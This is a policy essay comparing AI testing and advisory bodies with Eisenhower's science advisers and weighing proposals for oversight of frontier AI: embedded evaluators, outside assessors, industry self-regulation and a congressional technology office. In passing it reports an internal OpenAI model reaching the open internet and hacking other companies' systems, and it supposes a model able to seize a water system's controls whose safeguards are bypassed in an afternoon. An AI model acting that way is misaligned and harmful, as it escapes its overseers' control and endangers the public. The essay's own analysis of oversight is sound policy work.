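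Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the panel's scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but that governments need assessments that take account of political realities. Eisenhower could manage this conflict through his choice of advisers, but the UN panel has to satisfy governments that do not trust one another.

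### How the four bodies compare

| Feature | AI Security Institute | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust of the leader | Briefs the prime minister | Written for many governments | Advises the AI Office | Reports to all UN members |
| Classified access | Works with British security agencies; sees unreleased models by agreement | Relies on existing research | Can ask the Commission to demand developers' information | Civilian subjects only |
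| Technical expertise | Over 100 technical staff who run tests | About 100 contributors | Up to 60 part-time experts | 40 experts on a wide range of subjects |
| Conflicts of interest | Many staff from developers | Companies comment but do not control the text | Must be independent of AI providers; public declarations | Members disclose conflicts |
| Publication | Regular, but often leaves out companies' names | Public | No duty in the Act to publish alerts | Public |
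| Protection from dismissal | No statute | Depends on continued government support | EU law | General Assembly resolution |

The British institute is the most like PSAC, although its staff are full-time officials and can test a model themselves. The EU panel has the best legal protection, because a new Commission could not abolish it without changing the law, which requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. But the Commission chooses the members, so it could weaken the panel by appointing people who are unlikely to issue alerts.

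### Does spreading the advice protect it?

The events of 2026 suggest it protects publication. The Trump administration could halt its own testing center's public reports in June, but it could not order bodies abroad to do the same. The UN panel published its report three weeks later despite American opposition, which did not stop the latest *International AI Safety Report* either. In October the AI Security Institute published two studies of AI in biology, one of which found that removing dangerous material from a model's training data works but that further training may undo the effect.

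It does much less to protect access to models. Most leading developers are American, so a request from one White House office was enough to keep new models from the best-funded testing body in the world. If the White House had not relented, the institute could have examined these models only after their release, and perhaps not even then if the companies did not offer them abroad. It could still have tested Chinese open-weight models.

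The four bodies are also less independent of one another than one would expect from their different sponsors. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the institute's advisory board, and the institute runs the report's secretariat. The report and the UN panel both emphasize that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. They may well be right, but their agreement should not count as two separate findings. Bethe and Teller were a better check on each other because they started from opposite views.

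The international bodies' main disadvantage compared with PSAC is their distance from decisions. A PSAC panel's paper could reach Eisenhower within days, and he could then cancel a program. The UN panel reports to nearly 200 governments, most of which have no influence over the companies that build frontier models. The British institute can reach Burnham as quickly as PSAC reached Eisenhower, but Burnham cannot decide whether Anthropic trains its next model. The EU panel is better placed than either, because the Commission has legal power over any developer that wants to sell in Europe. But the panel acts only through the Commission, which may take months.

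Wide membership also makes secrets harder to share. Developers will not readily show an unreleased model to 40 people from dozens of countries, and governments will not show them intelligence about foreign weapons programs. A member of the UN panel who doubts a company's claims about its next model will usually have no way to check them, unlike Bethe in his dispute with Teller.

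## Proposals for better expert advice on frontier AI

Bethe could check Teller's claims because both men worked on the government's bombs. In the 1950s the government owned the weapons, the test sites and the secret data, and by law it owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country until 1964. It also paid for most of the research and decided who received a clearance. When PSAC needed a secret file, one official only had to persuade another to share it.

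### How frontier AI differs from nuclear weapons

Companies own the frontier AI models and most of the data about them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) writes that much of the crucial information about how AI is speeding up AI research remains inside the developers. Developers used to publish more. In 2020, OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail. Private ownership makes a security clearance less useful to an adviser, because it can give access to the NSA's files but not to OpenAI's.

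Governments may even learn about threats to their own secrets from a company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic disclosed a new way, found by its unreleased models, to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

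Developers also pay most of the specialists in frontier AI, which affects both what advisers know and whether they have conflicts of interest. A physicist who left a weapons laboratory for a university in 1958 could keep his clearance and still see new designs as a consultant. Someone who leaves an AI developer usually can no longer see the models it is developing, and may still own its shares.

The models also change much faster than weapons did. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. PSAC's pesticides panel took eight months to report. IFP estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, so it would more than double in that time. At the faster rate METR measured in November, it would grow almost fivefold. PSAC's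 system of part-time panels, which worked well for a missile that took years to build, is therefore less suited to AI.

A president also has less control over the result. Eisenhower could refuse to pay for a bomber, but a developer does not need federal money or a federal license to train a model. Trump did use export controls to stop access to Mythos and Fable, but Congress wrote those controls to keep technology from foreigners, and they are a crude way to act on a safety test.

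AI is easier to advise on than nuclear weapons were in one respect. Anyone with some skill and a modest budget can test a released model, whereas nobody outside the government could set off a bomb to check Teller's figures. Advice about released models is therefore more like PSAC's work on pesticides than its work on the test ban. It needs much less secrecy, though models that developers have not released are harder cases.

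### Access by law or purchase

Governments can get around some of these difficulties by passing laws. The EU has given the European Commission the power to demand a developer's documents and access to its models. American states have gone less far. California requires developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state carries out its law will affect AI policy well beyond California.

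IFP found that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model it was using internally had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would cover such cases by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

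The government can also buy access, for example by making it a condition of a contract. This gives it some influence, but a large developer may refuse the government's terms even when refusing is expensive, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

These replies are mostly right about models and documents. They are less convincing about people, because a law can make a company hand over its test results, but the government would still need officials who know which results to ask for. Bethe's panel had access to everything the government knew about underground explosions, but did not notice how limited that knowledge was.

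### More money and a direct line for the testing center

IFP wants Congress to give the US testing center at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its regular budget. That comes to about $457,000 for each of the 184 employees IFP had earlier proposed, and it would have to cover computing as well as salaries. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, has suggested $50 million to $100 million, so a larger budget has some support on the right.

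IFP considers the center's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the center to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and to place its own staff inside the developers to follow their main research projects. It would keep the center in the Commerce Department, which also has experts on chips and export controls, and would make that department the government's lead agency on frontier AI. The White House has instead been bringing the center's leaders under two of its own officials.

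This plan would have helped with two of PSAC's problems. A direct line would remove most of the layers of officials that kept PSAC's predecessor away from Truman. A staff of 184 would also be more likely than a panel of eleven people from one field to include the equivalent of a seismologist.

The main objection is that Congress could pay for all of this and the White House could still ignore it. In the summer of 2026 the center's results had little apparent effect on the fight over Mythos, and lack of money was not the reason. A direct line to an official also works only if that official wants to listen. IFP's list of new powers for the center does not include a right to publish, so the plan would not have stopped Nixon's staff from withholding Garwin's report on the supersonic transport.

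IFP also suggests that the center sign contracts with developers to support their safety research, for instance by subsidizing computing. This creates another risk, because the center might later have to criticize work it had paid for. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The center would spend much less and would not be a regulator, but a separate office could still make the payments to avoid a conflict of interest.

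### Outside assessors for the June 2026 order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to Trump's June order on testing models before release. Under the order, the director of the NSA both helps set the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, nobody outside the group that wrote the test can catch it.

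The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers. These are nonprofit or university laboratories that work almost entirely for the government, such as MITRE's national security center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their government agreements restrict other work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners."

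This would cost relatively little, because the research centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The federation admits that another step would add time. The delay matters more in a voluntary system, because every extra week gives a developer another reason not to take part.

A second group with the same clearances might have caught the weakness in the Geneva estimates, which rested on one small explosion. Albert Latter, who found the gap in Bethe's argument about underground cavities, worked at RAND, which had a similar relationship to the Air Force. But Latter was working at Teller's request and wanted to prove Bethe wrong. A laboratory hired to check the NSA's work would have less reason to look for mistakes, particularly since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays the laboratory.

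The federation's plan would also leave the results secret. It would make the government's private judgment more accurate, which is valuable, but it would not help if the White House understood a finding and disliked it. The June order covers only hacking, so the assessors might never see a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Mandatory testing and evaluators inside companies

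On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can build better AI, and a slower pace for frontier development generally. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian governments to get ahead.

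According to VandeHei and Allen, the law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and would let the government block a model's training or release. These powers would be much stronger than any in the June order.

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee but belongs to another organization. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to try this voluntarily by giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish the results. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

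METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

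That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but a company with something to hide would give the same one, so readers have to trust METR. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. PSAC's secret reports had the same weakness, although Teller could at least read and attack them. A law could restore some of that scrutiny by requiring that two competing evaluators, or the US testing center, see the full version.

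Other specialists have doubts about the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, wants evaluators to check specific safety claims made by a developer and report publicly on whether those claims hold up. PSAC's missile panel did something similar when it kept returning to compare a program with its managers' earlier promises. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about whether the science of testing is good enough and whether the evaluators are independent.

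David Sacks, the co-chair of PCAST, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. He argued that the plan imposes fixed costs that only large developers can absorb. A $5 million audit, for example, would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, and a company with $10 million half of it. Sacks was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses are starting to use.

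A threshold like the EU's, based on the amount of computing used in training, would address most of this concern by exempting most small models. But safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Congress would have to decide how much of that risk to accept to spare small companies the expense.

Even with a threshold, making every large developer wait 60 to 90 days would keep the leading company in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want Amodei, its chief executive, to set the pace for everyone. Amodei's interest is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, but a weaker reason to reject them, because Anthropic would also face the audits and delays. The company says it has already delayed the first stage of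 training its next model by six weeks. Sacks also has an interest, because stricter rules could reduce the value of his investments.

Embedded evaluators with a legal right to publish would have prevented PSAC's worst problem with secrecy. The White House could withhold Garwin's report because it owned the report, whereas METR owns its findings. Such evaluators would not have stopped PSAC from losing influence under Johnson and Nixon, because a president can ignore a published warning.

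The plan's political prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats could push a bill through the new Congress but may meet resistance from the White House.

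### An industry body that regulates itself

The September accord between Trump and six companies may lead to a permanent industry organization. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set one up for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

A well-known example from finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can overrule it. The AI accord has none of this so far. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and Basu summarized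 its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The advantages are low public cost and up-to-date knowledge. The companies could lend engineers who know the newest models, and could revise a standard in weeks. A president could not abolish the body as easily as Nixon abolished PSAC, because the government would not be paying for it.

Companies have little reason to be strict with themselves. Unless an outside agency could reject its standards, an industry body could easily repeat the failure of the National Academy's pesticide committees, which PSAC's report helped to correct. It could also raise antitrust problems if competitors used it to agree on when to release their products.

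### A technology office for Congress

Congress could also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995, by funding it again. The office's old budget would be nearly $50 million a year in today's dollars. Presidents customarily leave Congress's own budget alone, so this may be easier to pass than Amodei's plan.

Such an office would help Congress get technical advice that the president doesn't control, which PSAC was never meant to provide. Congress had to vote on the supersonic transport without seeing Garwin's report. An office of its own could have done a separate study, which Nixon could not have withheld.

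To avoid the delays of the old one, a revived office would need to publish short papers and update them often, as Bengio's team has started to do between editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. It would also compete for money with the Government Accountability Office's science team.

Access would be harder to fix, because developers would probably hesitate to show an unreleased model to an organization with twelve politicians on its board. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but a company can delay for months by contesting one. The office would therefore be most useful on released models and on work that other testers had already done. It would also be no better protected than before if a new majority decided to close it.

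### A finding that nobody in charge wants

Garwin's report on the supersonic transport was unwelcome to both Boeing and Nixon, and it became public only after a lawsuit.

Suppose that in 2027 testers find that an unreleased AI model can take over the controls of a city's water system. They also find a way around its safeguards in one afternoon. The developer has already announced a release date, and the president has praised the model as proof that the United States is ahead of China.

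This is plausible. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from late November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. The public learned of these opinions from journalists.

| Arrangement | Who sees the finding | Who receives a report | Who can publish it | Who could bury it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | The testing center and the developer | White House officials and some agencies | The developer or the White House | The developer and the White House together |
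| IFP's plan | The same, possibly sooner | Also a senior official, directly | The same as today | The same as today |
| The federation's plan | Also a cleared research laboratory | The agencies that decide | The same as today | The agencies and the developer |
| Amodei's plan | The developer and outside evaluators | Probably a federal agency | The evaluators, with some evidence removed | Nobody completely, if the law protects publication |
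| Industry body | The developer and the body's staff | Company boards or member companies | The body, if its members agree | The member companies |
| Office for Congress | The office, if a committee obtains the finding | Members of both parties | The office or a committee | A majority that sides with the president |

Government AI testers today mostly cannot take their concerns to the public as Garwin did. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, so a lawsuit like the one over his report would probably fail. Federal law also makes it a crime for government employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without permission. A tester at the center could resign and say that a model worried him, but he could not lawfully explain why in any detail.

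IFP's plan would get the finding to a cabinet member quickly. An honest cabinet member might argue with the president in private, as Killian sometimes did with Eisenhower. The plan's support for whistleblower protection might matter more. California already protects developers' employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger, and a pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would strengthen protection nationally. An engineer at the company could then take the finding to a committee of Congress with less fear of losing his job.

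If the federation's assessors were involved, at least two institutions would know about the water system. Officials would find it harder to call the result a mistake, and some might insist on warning the operators of critical infrastructure. But if the assessors were overruled, they could not tell the public, because the test is classified.

Amodei's plan does best on publication, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a mild real example. It agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and METR was able to publish that conclusion. The government would also have trouble classifying such a finding, because it can generally classify only information that it owns, controls or paid for.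 The exception is nuclear weapons data, which the law treats as secret no matter who produces it.

The METR example is limited because the finding, though awkward for Anthropic, did not threaten a release, and Anthropic had volunteered for the review. A developer facing the loss of a major product might remove far more evidence or choose a friendlier evaluator the next time. The law should therefore require developers to give access to evaluators chosen by a public agency. It should also give those evaluators the right to publish their overall conclusions even if the developer objects.

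The industry body might do better than its critics expect if it were told before a model's release that the safeguards were inadequate. The developer's competitors would have the technical skill to confirm the finding and would welcome a delay. But each would also know that its own model might be next, so they would have reason to settle the matter quietly. The developer might fix the safeguards, which matters most, but the public would never hear how close the developer had come to releasing the model without the fixes.

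Congress is the hardest place to keep the finding secret, because any member of a committee that had it could read it aloud in a hearing without fear of prosecution. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027 and will have a political reason to embarrass Trump. The risk of disclosure will make developers more reluctant to share anything voluntarily with a congressional office.

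Publication would still not stop the release. Under Amodei's plan the government could block it, but the officials with that power would presumably work for the same president who had praised the model. The 60- to 90-day wait is more promising in this respect, because it would apply to every sufficiently powerful model without anyone having to decide that a particular finding was serious. During the wait, the developer could not use the model to build its successor, but the wait alone would not prevent a public release.
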